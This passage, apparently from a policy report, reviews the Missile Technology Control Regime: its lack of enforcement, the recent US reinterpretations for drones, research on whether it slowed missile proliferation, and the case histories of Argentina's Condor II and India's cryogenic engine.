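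The last change matters most for a technology that keeps improving, because a test of intent does not go out of date as a numerical limit does. But such a test is also much easier to evade, because a government that wants to make a sale can decide that the evidence of the buyer's intent is too weak.

### What the regime lacks

The regime is not based on a treaty. Under its guidelines, the decision to export "remains the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government", and the members never decide on licences as a group. Nobody verifies that members follow the rules, and the regime has no penalties for breaking them. It also has no secretariat. France acts as the point of contact, and members take turns as chair. Alberque and Wright say that finding a chair has sometimes required last-minute lobbying. Decisions need consensus, so Italy was able to hold up India's application to join over the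 arrest of two Italian servicemen.

China is the most important supplier outside the regime. It has agreed to apply the guidelines and has asked to join, but in 2018 its application was still stalled over doubts about its enforcement. Spector quotes two former American officials who said China had pledged to halt missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000. Chinese firms kept selling missile-related technology to Iran, Pakistan and others. American officials mostly blamed weak enforcement rather than deliberate policy, though Spector thinks the long record leaves many questions unanswered.

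Even among members, the no-undercut policy works only if each quickly learns what the others have refused. *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that this often did not happen. Depending on the regime, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never reported a refusal. Some may have had nothing to report, and others, including Australia, France and Japan, informally discouraged applications they expected to refuse, which left no refusal on record.

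The auditors could not tell how late the MTCR's reports were, because the State Department's records gave only the month of each refusal. (The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* cites the audit for a claim that 65 per cent of MTCR members failed to report on time, but the audit contains no such finding.) Notices of reported refusals went out to the other members on paper, once a month. The chair of one of the regimes told the auditors that a month was more than enough time for a buyer to find another seller. MTCR members did not report the exports they approved, so it was hard to know whether any of them had approved a sale that another had refused.

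Changes to the list also take years to reach national law. In December 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations for Missile Technology Items* (2023) updated American rules to match changes that members had agreed in 2018, 2019 and 2021. The changes can be small. The MTCR's 82-page *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) marks new wording in only one item.

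### Sanctions and the price of admission

US sanctions have provided much of the enforcement that the guidelines lack. The Arms Export Control Act provides for sanctions over missile-related trade, and the United States has repeatedly sanctioned Chinese suppliers, including Norinco in 2003 and Xinshidai in 2004 over exports to Iran. Spector notes that states can gain an exemption from sanctions under the act by pledging to the United States that they will follow the guidelines, as Israel has done. The law therefore gives states outside the regime a reason to follow rules they did not write. But the threat of sanctions is weak against a firm that needs little from the United States, and in 2017 the United States was still sanctioning Chinese firms for helping North Korea's weapons programmes.

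The UN Security Council has made parts of the regime binding by using the Annex to define which missile-related goods its embargoes on North Korea and Iran covered. Those embargoes required states to refuse exports that the guidelines would have left to their discretion.

Admission gave the United States another way to limit other countries' missile programmes. A new member needs every existing member's consent, and in several cases the United States withheld its support until the applicant agreed to get rid of its Category I missiles. It also required South Africa to end space-launcher programmes that could have served military purposes. India, however, joined in 2016 and kept its missiles. The United States can use admission this way only before a state joins, because afterwards the state has a veto of its own.

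The regime grew from seven members to 32 by 1998. Only Bulgaria, South Korea and India have joined since. According to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia are formally recognized as "unilateral adherents", which promise to follow the guidelines without joining. Growth brought in more suppliers, but not all of them could enforce the rules. In 2002 American officials told GAO that Russia, by then a member of the MTCR and two other regimes, still had no effective export control system. Some officials thought it better to have Russia inside anyway, where they could influence it.

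### Changing the rules by rereading them

Since 2017 the main pressure on the regime has come from the United States, which started it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) traces the dispute over drones. The United States presented a first paper to the other members in 2017, and in March 2018 it proposed moving drones below a certain speed from Category I to Category II. Ford (2019), then in charge of non-proliferation at the State Department, made the official argument in *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime*. He said that many large drones now met the Category I criteria without posing much of a threat as carriers of weapons of mass destruction, and that suppliers outside the regime were selling them anyway. The U.S. proposal would have kept cruise missiles and advanced combat drones in Category I.

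The proposal never gained consensus, so on 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II items. This did not change the Annex, because the United States was using the discretion that the guidelines leave to each government. The Biden administration kept the policy.

Vann Van Diepen, a former American non-proliferation official, warned in 2018 that easing the rules for drones could legitimise easing them later for conventionally armed missiles. In January 2025 President Biden signed a memorandum that, according to the White House (2025), allows more flexible case-by-case review of some Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for partners with strong export controls. It keeps a general policy against supporting military missile programmes in countries outside the regime, and rules out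 transfers of "complete production facilities" with everything needed to make a Category I system independently. Van Diepen, in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* (2025), reads this as reaffirming the ban on exporting factories, the regime's only absolute rule. The word "complete" might still allow the sale of part of a production line.

Two former White House officials, Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, defend the memorandum in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* (2025). They say that the presumption of denial had come to feel like a flat refusal even to close allies, so companies stopped thinking it worthwhile to apply. They also argue that allies with strong conventional missiles have less reason to build nuclear weapons, so some missile exports would help non-proliferation. Van Diepen's main objection is that other governments can claim the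 same discretion and sell to America's adversaries, especially if they call the technology space-related. He has a point about how one exception can lead to others, since a regime without penalties depends heavily on members' reluctance to be the first to bend a rule. It is harder to say how much American restraint was still holding other governments back by 2025.

The second Trump administration went further on drones. On 15 September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. Reuters (2025) reported that the change made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department still called the regime important to national security.

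Some American analysts now want to drop the presumption of denial for allies. Karako would replace it with a presumption of approval for the closest allies, while keeping strict controls on exports to rivals. In *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Embree and Fein (2026) urge Congress to remove most MTCR limits from American law. They complain that even AUKUS, the defence pact with Britain and Australia, excludes almost all MTCR items from its licence-free trade.

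The controls on space rockets may change next. In an August 2026 policy, the White House ordered the State and Commerce Departments to update their export controls on space transport technology for allies and partners within 120 days, by mid-December 2026. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* (2026) points out that earlier high-level policy changes had barely reached the detailed regulations that space companies have to follow.

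## What studies of the missile regime found

By the 2000s, fewer states were developing long-range ballistic missiles than in 1987, when the MTCR began. Supporters and critics agree on this, but disagree about how much of the decline the regime caused and how much credit it deserves given that North Korea still built a missile that can reach the United States.

### Fewer programmes

*Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (Karp, 2012), written for the regime's twenty-fifth anniversary, counted the countries interested in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which fly more than 5,500 kilometres. Karp cites a Pentagon study that found roughly a dozen countries actively considering ICBMs in the late 1980s. By 2012 he saw four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and Pakistan. That count may be too high, because India's new missile had a range of about 5,000 kilometres and Karp included Pakistan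 only because nobody could rule it out.

Cirincione (2005), in *The Declining Ballistic Missile Threat, 2005*, applied a firmer test than whether a state was "considering" a missile. He counted states with active programmes to develop intermediate- or long-range missiles, leaving out the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The number fell from eight in 1987 to five in 2005. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and South Africa dropped off the list, India and Israel stayed on it, and Iran, North Korea and Pakistan joined it. Cirincione noted that the 2005 states were poorer and less technologically advanced than those of 1987.

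A list of worrying states can also shrink while their missiles remain. Karp acknowledges that by 2012 concern centred on Iran and North Korea partly because MTCR members had come to accept, to varying degrees, the missiles of India and Pakistan. Other countries had persuaded the United States and its allies to stop seeing them as threats. Some joined the regime on terms that let them keep part of what they had. South Korea, for example, joined in 2001 only after being assured that it could build smaller missiles and large space launchers. Karp defends these deals as the reason the regime grew, but they make the shorter list weaker evidence of restraint.

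The number of missiles in the world is an even worse measure of the regime's success. By Cirincione's count, long-range missiles fell from 4,040 in 1987 to 1,967 in 2005, and intermediate-range missiles fell from 778 to 20. Export controls contributed little to this decline, nearly all of which came from the United States, Russia, France and Britain changing their own forces, largely under arms control treaties.

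Over the same period, five more countries (India, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia) obtained medium-range missiles, which fly between 1,000 and 3,000 kilometres. Cirincione traces all of these missiles except India's mainly to technology from North Korea or China, neither of which belonged to the regime.

### Counting the holders

In 2018 Spector counted the states that had missiles, rather than those trying to develop them, and sorted the world's states into three groups. Ten had both weapons of mass destruction and powerful missiles: the nine nuclear-armed states and Syria, which had chemical weapons. A second group had powerful missiles but no weapons of mass destruction, including Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan, Yemen, possibly Ukraine, and a few owners of ageing Soviet Scuds. The great majority of states had neither. Spector concluded that the spread of missiles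 able to deliver weapons of mass destruction had been "suppressed to a remarkable degree".

The map covers a single date, so it cannot show how the spread changed after 1987. It also depends on which missiles are counted. Spector names five Middle Eastern states with powerful missiles and leaves out Egypt, whose Scuds he considers probably obsolete. NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, counts eleven states because it includes missiles that approach the MTCR's Category I threshold as well as those that exceed it.

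Some of the additional holders bought their missiles from the United States, the regime's founder. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Current Trends in Ballistic Missile Proliferation* lists American sales of the short-range ATACMS missile to Turkey in 1996, the United Arab Emirates in 2010 and Bahrain in 2019, among others. Because these sales took place within the export control system, a rising number of holders may be due to sales that members chose to allow as well as proliferation they failed to prevent.

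Older totals suggest that the number of holders changed little for some time. Fetter (1991), in *Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, cites a SIPRI estimate that 25 countries had acquired ballistic missiles or were trying to. Cirincione found 25 holders in 2005, not counting the five recognised nuclear powers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one includes countries that were still trying to acquire missiles. The breakup of the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia also created new missile owners without any missile exports.

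Arms Control Today's *Missile Proliferation Poses Global Risk* quotes an analyst who said that more states than ever had ballistic and cruise missiles, but that it was debatable whether the spread was accelerating. New types of land-attack cruise missile had appeared at the same rate in the 2010s as in the 2000s. The number of states with missiles can reach a record even as the spread slows, because it rises whenever more states acquire missiles than give them up.

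Counts of producers outside the regime have a different problem, because they omit producers that have joined. Lewis (2021), in *Missile Proliferation*, found nine countries outside the regime with some domestic capacity to make ballistic or cruise missiles. This count excluded India, which was a member by then.

### Who deserves the credit

*U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997), a history of the regime's first decade, makes the strongest claim for its effect. Bowen concluded that the MTCR had "dramatically" slowed the spread of missiles by raising the economic and political costs of building them. By January 1993, Argentina had cancelled its Condor II missile, largely because of the members' embargo and American pressure, and Brazil was struggling to get parts for its rockets. North Korea was the only country still willing to export complete missiles in violation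 of the guidelines. The book gives detailed evidence of how the controls worked, but no figures for the added cost or the length of the delays.

Ten years later, Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu reviewed much the same successes in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back* (2007) and offered another explanation for each. Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa had changed course at least as much because of domestic politics and safer neighbourhoods. Egypt wanted to protect its peace with Israel and about $2 billion a year in American aid. Iraq left the Condor project to build its own missiles, which a war and years of UN inspections then dismantled. Taiwan and South Korea gave up ballistic missile programmes but went on to develop sophisticated cruise missiles.

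Spector concedes most of this. He writes that outside events, including changes of leadership, the Soviet collapse, the Gulf War and the wish of many states to join the Western economy, helped "virtually all" of the regime's successes. He thinks the regime mattered because diplomats already had an agreed standard to press on governments when such opportunities arose. Sidhu accepts that the embargo contributed in the strongest cases. They therefore disagree less than their verdicts suggest, mainly about whether those governments would have given up their missiles anyway once politics had turned against keeping them.

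They also disagree about some of the facts. Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to transfer M-9 and M-11 missiles to Pakistan as a success. Sidhu lists China's shipment of the same missiles to Pakistan among the regime's failures, and Karp, who generally sides with Spector, also writes that China supplied M-11s in 1992 and 1993. Spector says the regime impeded India's long-range rockets in the 1990s, while Sidhu claims that even the regime's most ardent supporters admit it did not slow India significantly.

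Sidhu's best-known phrase, that the regime's achievements were "minimal at best and dubious at worst", refers to its effect on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The regime's founders hoped that states without missiles would have less reason to acquire such weapons, but Sidhu doubts that this happened. For instance, none of Egypt, Iraq and Syria had yet joined both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions. Spector suggests that the influence ran the other way, and that governments that had already renounced their nuclear or chemical weapons found it easier to give up the missiles that might have carried them. If he is right, the renunciation of those weapons, rather than missile controls, explains part of the decline in missiles, which supports Sidhu's case.

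Sidhu also argues that the regime encouraged some of the programmes it was meant to stop. Indian officials justified work on critical components partly as protection against foreign embargoes. Israel, India and Pakistan all tested missiles between 1987 and 1989, partly, Sidhu thinks, to make a point about the new regime. An embargo may well have helped Indian engineers win funding. But the tests are weak evidence that the regime encouraged missile programmes, because missiles tested within a year or two of its announcement came from programmes that had already begun.

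*Beyond the MTCR* (Mistry 2003) takes a position between the two camps, arguing that the regime may temporarily reduce a state's determination to build ballistic missiles but cannot prevent their eventual development. Mistry's book, *Containing Missile Proliferation*, examines groups of countries, from Argentina, Brazil and South Africa to North Korea and Iran. Case studies like these can trace refused shipments and cabinet decisions that a count would miss. But determination is hard to observe. A government that loses interest after an embargo may have been discouraged by it, or may have had little interest to begin with. The claim about eventual development is also hard to test, because it has no deadline and so is not refuted by a country that has gone thirty years without a long-range missile.

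### What the statistical studies add

There is little quantitative work on the subject. *Ballistic Missiles and International Conflict* (2013) reported "almost no theoretical or empirical scholarship on ballistic missiles". Its analysis of data from 1946 to 2007 found that states with ballistic missiles were more likely to start international crises. That is a reason to care about the spread of missiles, but it does not show what slows it.

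*Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Barkley 2008) comes closest to a direct test of the regime. It followed 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 and estimated what made a country more likely to acquire ballistic missiles. The probability rose with the number of bordering states that had them and with the spread of surface-to-air missiles, which could shoot down bombers but were little use against ballistic missiles. International norms arising from the MTCR lowered the probability, but not enough to offset the effect of missile-armed neighbours.

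Only ten of the 31 years Barkley studied fall after 1987. Those ten include the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Gulf War, so it is hard for any statistical model to separate the regime's effect from everything else that changed. There were also few acquisitions. The data cover up to 3,689 combinations of country and year, but the SIPRI estimate suggests that only about two dozen countries had ballistic missiles or wanted them.

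*The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017), an undergraduate research paper by Knox at the University of Pennsylvania, lists the ballistic missiles that every country held as of May 2017. Knox concluded that the regime had slowed the spread of missiles and that new missile powers had only fairly basic ones. The attention to quality is valuable because most assessments leave it out. But spread can also slow without controls, because once the states that most want a weapon have it, fewer are left to acquire it. The list also omits missiles that countries had scrapped before 2017, so it is hard to use for measuring change since the 1980s. Knox also noted that importing missiles can help a country start making its own, and that some of the regime's members had subverted it.

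*Climbing the Ladder* (Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues, 2022) compiles data on every land-attack cruise missile that national militaries deployed between 1991 and 2015. Among states that had such missiles, MTCR members tended to have more sophisticated ones. The regime may have caused this by letting members trade with one another while denying technology to outsiders, or technically advanced countries may have been more likely to join. The data begin four years after the regime did, so they cannot show whether the gap existed before the regime.

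None of these studies isolates the regime's effect, but better data are now available. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Technology Data (v1.0)*, record which states had adopted each of 29 arms technologies in each year from 1816 to 2023. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes a version with 31 technologies, including ballistic missiles. A researcher could use it to check whether the spread of ballistic missiles slowed more after 1987 than the spread of weapons that no supplier regime restricted. Nobody seems to have published that comparison yet.

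### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The MTCR's guidelines apply to exports to every country at once, so researchers have no comparison group and must compare the years before and after the regime began. The Cold War ended soon after it began, which makes the regime's effects hard to isolate. Moscow stopped arming many of its clients, and wars between states became rarer. Karp thinks these changes made large missile forces harder to justify, whatever they cost.

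It is also unclear when the "after" period should begin. According to Bowen, West European firms were still supplying the Condor project in the winter of 1987–88, although several of their governments had just founded the regime. The members held their first policy meeting in September 1988 and had substantially tightened their controls only by early 1993. The regime thus became effective in the same years that the Soviet Union collapsed.

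The behaviour of members is just as hard to interpret. Former Warsaw Pact states scrapped their Scuds while trying to get into NATO and the European Union, and might have done so without the MTCR. States that had already decided to give up missiles had good reason to join, because membership gave them easier access to Western technology. Even if a study found that members gave up more missiles than non-members, that would be weak evidence that joining made them do it.

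A count of countries with missiles also ignores how good those missiles are. Seventeen of Cirincione's 25 holders had nothing better than the Scud-B or similar missiles, with ranges of 300 kilometres or less, and many of those missiles were old and badly maintained. Each of these countries still counts the same as North Korea. If export controls mainly make weapons worse, a count of holders would miss most of their effect.

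Comparing ballistic and cruise missiles partly gets around the problem of the Cold War, because both kinds of programme went through the same political upheaval. The regime covered both, but Karp found that the number of countries developing long-range rockets fell while the number investing in cruise missiles rose. A general loss of interest in missiles would not produce that pattern. Something held back ballistic missiles in particular, plausibly the tighter controls on them. But cruise missile technology was also becoming simpler, and demand for cruise missiles was much greater after the 1991 Gulf War, so the controls may not explain the whole difference.

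American intelligence agencies predicted in 1995 that no country beyond the major nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states in the next 15 years. Bowen reports that their reasoning relied heavily on the MTCR. A review panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, criticised them for expecting too much of a voluntary arrangement. The prediction came true, but possibly for reasons other than the MTCR, so it is only rough evidence that the regime worked.

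In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld was much more pessimistic. It said that a country with a well-developed Scud industry could test an ICBM within about five years of deciding to, because foreign help was readily available, and that North Korea and Iran had already decided to. North Korea first tested an ICBM in 2017, about fourteen years later than the forecast implied. The gap reflects the commission's errors as well as any delay that export controls imposed. Cirincione considered the forecast alarmist from the start, and North Korea had suspended its missile tests for part of the period.

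### Average results and the hardest cases

The same history can look like a success or a failure, depending on what one counts.

| What one counts | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| States considering ICBMs | About 12 (late 1980s) | 4 (2012) | Karp |
| States developing intermediate- or long-range missiles, besides the five recognised nuclear powers | 8 (1987) | 5 (2005) | Cirincione |
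| States with ballistic missiles | 25 had or sought them (1991) | 25 had them, besides the five (2005) | Fetter; Cirincione |
| States newly acquiring medium-range missiles | | 5 (late 1980s to 2005) | Cirincione |
| Reach of North Korea's missiles | About 300 km, with Scuds (1980s) | About 8,000 km (2018) | Cirincione; Spector |

Karp noticed that people had changed how they judged the regime. At first they asked how many programmes it could stop or deprive of supplies. After most of its early targets had quit, scaled back or turned to civilian rockets, they asked whether it could stop Iran and North Korea. By that later standard, the regime would be a total failure even if it had succeeded everywhere except in the two most determined countries.

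The hardest cases still deserve a lot of weight, because one hostile state with a nuclear-armed ICBM may be more dangerous than several with short-range rockets. They also show that the controls depended on suppliers' cooperation and on buyers' need for imports. Spector attributes the growth of the Iranian and North Korean programmes partly to secret collaboration between the two, which the regime could do little to stop. Karp cites evidence that both countries still relied on foreign technology, some of it Russian, although Russia had joined the regime in 1995. He also reports Uzi Rubin's view that Iran's industry had advanced so far that imports could speed its progress but no longer determined it.

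Pessimists usually emphasise these cases, or drones. Van Ham (2017), in *The MTCR at 30*, argues that members' strict application of the guidelines neither stopped proliferation nor significantly delayed it, because countries such as China stepped in when members refused to sell. The argument is most convincing for drones and dual-use goods, which had other sellers. It is less convincing for long-range ballistic missiles, which few suppliers were willing to export. Van Ham also does not measure how quickly buyers found replacements.

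According to the Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, a report for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff found that the regime's effectiveness in controlling Category I systems "had eroded". The Hudson Institute took this to mean that the regime had never achieved its core purpose. But "eroded" implies that the regime had once been more effective, and the criticism in the military report was partly about Chinese drones.

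Alberque and Wright credit the regime with buying time and helping to slow or stop several missile programmes, including India's and South Korea's. But they also conclude that it failed to resolve the concerns that led to its creation, because a growing number of states have accurate long-range missiles and ignore the guidelines.

### What holds on every measure

The most reliable findings are those that writers concede against their own position. Sidhu, a critic of the regime, accepts that it helped reduce the number of ballistic missile programmes. Karp and Spector admire the regime but acknowledge that it could not stop states that were determined to build missiles and could get help from outside the regime. It therefore probably contributed to the decline in long-range ballistic missile programmes, mainly among governments that had other reasons to stop.

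That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies draw on the same few countries and often on one another. Spector's list of successes, for example, cites both Bowen and Mistry. Almost every favourable account includes the Condor project, so new evidence about why Argentina cancelled it could weaken several of them.

The evidence is weakest on the size of the regime's effect. Bowen and Alberque and Wright say that the regime made missiles more expensive, but neither estimates by how much, and nobody has used the aggregate record to estimate how many years the regime gained. Falling costs make the record even harder to interpret. Karp observes that long-range rockets were becoming simpler and cheaper to build during the same decades in which countries stopped trying to build them. He adds that several of those countries kept developing space launchers, so they had not given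 up their missiles for lack of technical ability. He concludes that as technical barriers erode, containing missiles depends increasingly on norms and on whether governments want them at all.

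## Ballistic missile programmes that stopped, slowed or went on

The histories of individual programmes can show which part a state failed to get after a supplier refused a shipment, what the state used instead and, in two cases, roughly how many years it lost. Totals of programmes and missiles do not include these details.

### Condor II

An arms embargo helped start Argentina's Condor II missile programme. During the Falklands War of 1982, France cut off supplies and left Argentina with five Exocet anti-ship missiles, while the Argentine air force struggled to fight more than 400 miles out to sea. According to NTI, the air force then gave up its short-range Condor I and set out to build a two-stage missile that could carry 500 kilograms for 1,000 kilometres, far enough to hit the islands from the mainland. Argentina maintained that it was building a satellite launcher.

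Egypt and Iraq joined because they wanted a missile that could reach Israel. Iraq agreed to provide over $3 billion, about three-quarters of the money. Egypt would use its good relations with Washington to obtain technology, and Argentina would develop the solid-fuel motor and test the missile. According to Bowen, American intelligence concluded in 1988 that the project aimed to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. Argentina had little experience with rockets, so it relied on more than 150 West European engineers and 20 firms. French and West German companies worked on guidance, and an Italian company supplied motors.

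The MTCR should have cut off most of these suppliers in 1987, but its members were slow to enforce it. A criminal case did more immediate damage. In 1988 American prosecutors charged the Egyptian-born Abdelkader Helmy with conspiring to export missile materials for the project. He later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds of a carbon fabric used in rocket nozzles. Egypt's president sacked his defence minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989. The historian Owen Sirrs, whom NTI cites, thinks the indictment essentially broke up the supply network.

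By then the missile also had serious technical problems. The CIA's *Iraqi Ballistic Missile Developments* (1990), a secret assessment that the agency released in 2019, reported that Argentina had repeatedly tried and failed to hold a first flight test, mainly because of trouble with guidance and control. It attributed the standstill in Argentina and Egypt to international pressure, the MTCR and technical setbacks. These causes are hard to separate, because Argentina had been getting guidance technology, among other things, from Europe.

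The project was also running out of money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Badr-2000*, an account of the Iraqi side, says that by 1987 or early 1988 Iraq was unhappy with the slow pace and suspected its partners of siphoning off funds. Iraq signed a new contract for only 17 missiles, soon realised that it would not get even those, and ended its contracts in late 1988. The project was slow partly because the technology had to be acquired covertly, so the controls probably helped to drive away its main investor. Dinshaw Mistry estimates that finishing the missile alone would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion, when Argentine prices were rising by 40 per cent a month and the country had fallen behind on its foreign debt.

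Carlos Menem became president in 1989, during this crisis. When he visited Washington that September, American officials told him that Argentina risked losing credits and funding if it kept the Condor. Menem overruled his air force and ended the programme in 1990, and his defence minister announced the dismantling in May 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993) reported that Argentina had finally handed over some "missing" components and wanted the right to buy sensitive American technology in return. A memorandum signed in February 1993 had already authorised sales of advanced computers, nuclear technology and aeronautical guidance systems. Argentina joined the MTCR the same year.

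The embargo that Bowen credits with much of this outcome delayed the missile and made it more expensive, but it probably would not have ended the programme in a richer country or one still under military rule. Argentina also kept some of what it had learned. FAS's *Missile Programs* says that by 2008 the country was reusing Condor technology and facilities for a satellite launcher, the Tronador.

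### What Iraq did next

Iraq kept working on the Condor II missile after its partners gave up. From 1989 it dealt directly with the European companies or their middlemen and built its own factories for the missile. In July 1990 the CIA estimated that Iraq could start producing the Condor II by the early 1990s if foreign help continued, and by the mid-to-late 1990s if it stopped. A complete cut-off would therefore have delayed production by perhaps four or five years. The agency thought a complete cut-off was impossible, and warned that a partial one might have only a short-term effect because Iraq was building plants to make the materials it had been importing.

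Nobody can check that forecast, because Iraq invaded Kuwait a month later. War and UN inspections then ended the programme, and the inspectors concluded that Iraq had never produced a complete missile. Iraq remained interested even after it lost the factories. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, traced a secret project of 2000 or 2001 for a large solid-fuel missile to the Condor.

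In the meantime, Iraq developed a cruder alternative from its Soviet Scud-B missiles, which had a range of 300 kilometres, about half the distance to Tehran. In 1987 its engineers extended the range to at least 600 kilometres by greatly reducing the payload. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* says that by April 1988 Iraq was making three of these modified missiles, called al-Husayns, a day. It fired almost 200 of them at Iran in less than seven weeks. The CIA estimated that half of al-Husayns would land within about 2,300 metres of their target, compared with 750 metres for the Condor II. Iraq would have wanted a stopgap for its war with Iran in any case, but the comparison gives some idea of how much worse its weapons were without the Condor.

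Iraq also became better at evading controls. UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, compiled by the UN inspectors, says the MTCR impeded the joint missile and slowed Iraq's other missile projects. Iraq responded by using brokers and false end-user certificates, switching to countries with weaker controls, stockpiling parts and trying to buy whole companies for their technology. Each extra middleman and bank account raised the price. This is direct evidence that the controls increased Iraq's costs, but the inspectors did not calculate by how much.

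### Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan

Brazil wanted a satellite launcher and several ballistic missiles, and had already used civilian rocket technology to develop the missiles. The United States persuaded France not to sell Brazil rocket engine technology, but American policy was not entirely consistent. Brazil had sent seven rocket casings to the United States for heat treatment, which strengthens the metal. The Pentagon thought returning them would violate missile policy, but the State Department did not want to weaken President Collor, who favoured non-proliferation, and the United States returned the casings.

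Brazil ended two missile programmes in the early 1990s but kept its launcher. Karp writes that it joined the MTCR in 1995 after winning American technical help with the launcher, so it was induced to join with much the same kind of technology that suppliers had been refusing to sell. Its motive for building missiles had also weakened, since Brazil and Argentina, formerly rivals in rocketry, had agreed in 1989 to cooperate on the peaceful use of space. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Brazil was long excluded from the regime because others saw it as a potential provider of cheap satellite launches.

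South Africa's main supplier was Israel, which was helping it develop a medium-range rocket. The United States threatened to sanction the Israeli firms involved and to cut back defence business with others. Israel agreed to follow the MTCR guidelines and ended the work. The United States also imposed two-year sanctions on South Africa's state arms company and argued that its planned satellite launcher would never make money in a market full of proven rockets. South Africa abandoned both the missile and the launcher in 1994, the year apartheid ended, so it is hard to say how long the programme would have survived if Israel had kept helping.

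In 1990, Taiwan gave up a space launcher that could have doubled as a missile. Bowen says the United States persuaded Taiwan and South Korea to suspend their launcher projects with an argument from the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the Pentagon. RAND claimed that new launchers would not earn back their development costs, so their owners would be tempted to sell the technology. Taiwan also depended on American arms and protection, so the economic argument was probably not the only reason it agreed.

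### India's engine

India's attempt to get a Russian rocket engine is the best-documented case of a delay. The cryogenic engine burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which produce a lot of thrust for their weight but have to be kept below minus 253 and minus 183 degrees Celsius, respectively. India's space agency, ISRO, needed such an engine for the upper stage of the GSLV, a rocket meant to put communications satellites of up to 2.5 tonnes into high orbits.

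According to The Hindu, an ISRO team recommended in 1983 that India build its own cryogenic engine, but the agency spent years deciding whether to build or buy one. In January 1991 it ordered two complete stages from the Soviet company Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make them in India. The United States said this violated the MTCR and imposed sanctions on both organisations in May 1992. Russia backed out of the agreement a year later. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *India Succeeds in Return-to-Flight Launch of GSLV* (2014), Russia agreed to follow the MTCR and withhold the technology from India as part of the deal that brought it into the International Space Station. Russia could still sell finished engines, and India eventually bought seven.

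ISRO started its own engine project in April 1994. There are several ways to measure how late it was.

| Milestone | Expected | Happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GSLV launch, with a Russian engine | 1996–97 (published plan) | April 2001 | 4–5 years |
| First flight of the Indian engine | 1997 (ISRO's chairman, speaking in 1993) | April 2010, failed | 13 years |
| First successful flight of the Indian engine | 1997 (the same forecast) | January 2014 | 16–17 years |
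| First successful flight of the Indian engine | 2003 (ISRO engineers, privately, in 1993) | January 2014 | 10–11 years |

The planned date for the first launch comes from Down To Earth's *Cosmic advances*, which described a plan that already assumed Russian engines. That launch still slipped by four or five years, so ISRO's schedules were optimistic even when it did not have to build the engine. The Indian engine's flights are publicly recorded, and a government answer to the Parliament of India (2014) confirmed that the first successful one was on 5 January 2014.

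These dates suggest that the denial delayed the engine by roughly 6 to 12 years. In forecasting four years, the chairman assumed that India had already acquired much of the technology, so his forecast is a reasonable guide to how fast ISRO expected to go with Russian help. The engineers, who presumably knew how much was missing, expected ten years, which suggests a delay of about six. A second method is to take the 16 or 17 years by which the engine missed the chairman's date and subtract the four or five years by which ISRO was late anyway, which leaves about 12. Neither method is precise, but both give a more plausible delay than the full 20 years between the start of the project and its first success.

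Some of that delay had other causes. Frontline, an Indian magazine, argues that India would have mastered cryogenic engines much earlier if ISRO had continued an older project for a partly cryogenic engine. ISRO's leaders had instead put their engineers and money into the Viking, a licensed French engine. Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal curbs hit cryogenic engine project* also attributes some of the delay to the jailing of one of the cryogenic engine project's directors. After the failed flight in 2010, ISRO needed more than three years to fix the engine and try again.

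The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) calls the denial a major reason for the delay, but says the challenges were technological and warns Indians against seeing themselves purely as victims. The two explanations are compatible, because a denial of know-how causes delay by making technological challenges harder to solve. ISRO had the Russian design but lacked experience with, for example, vacuum brazing, which is used to join parts of the thrust chamber. The process took considerable time to learn, and Russian engineers could have taught it.

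The purchased engines also reduced the effect. The GSLV carried a 1.5-tonne satellite on its first flight in 2001 and a 2.1-tonne one in 2007, so India had a launcher for most of the period, but a weaker one than it wanted. Any extra cost is harder to estimate. The Wire's *Why ISRO's New Engine and Mk III Rocket Are Reasons to Forget* puts the original deal at 2.3 billion rupees for two engines, technology and training, while a later answer to the Parliament of India put spending on the seven Russian stages at 3.92 billion rupees. The second figure covers more hardware but no know-how, and neither includes India's spending on developing its own engine.

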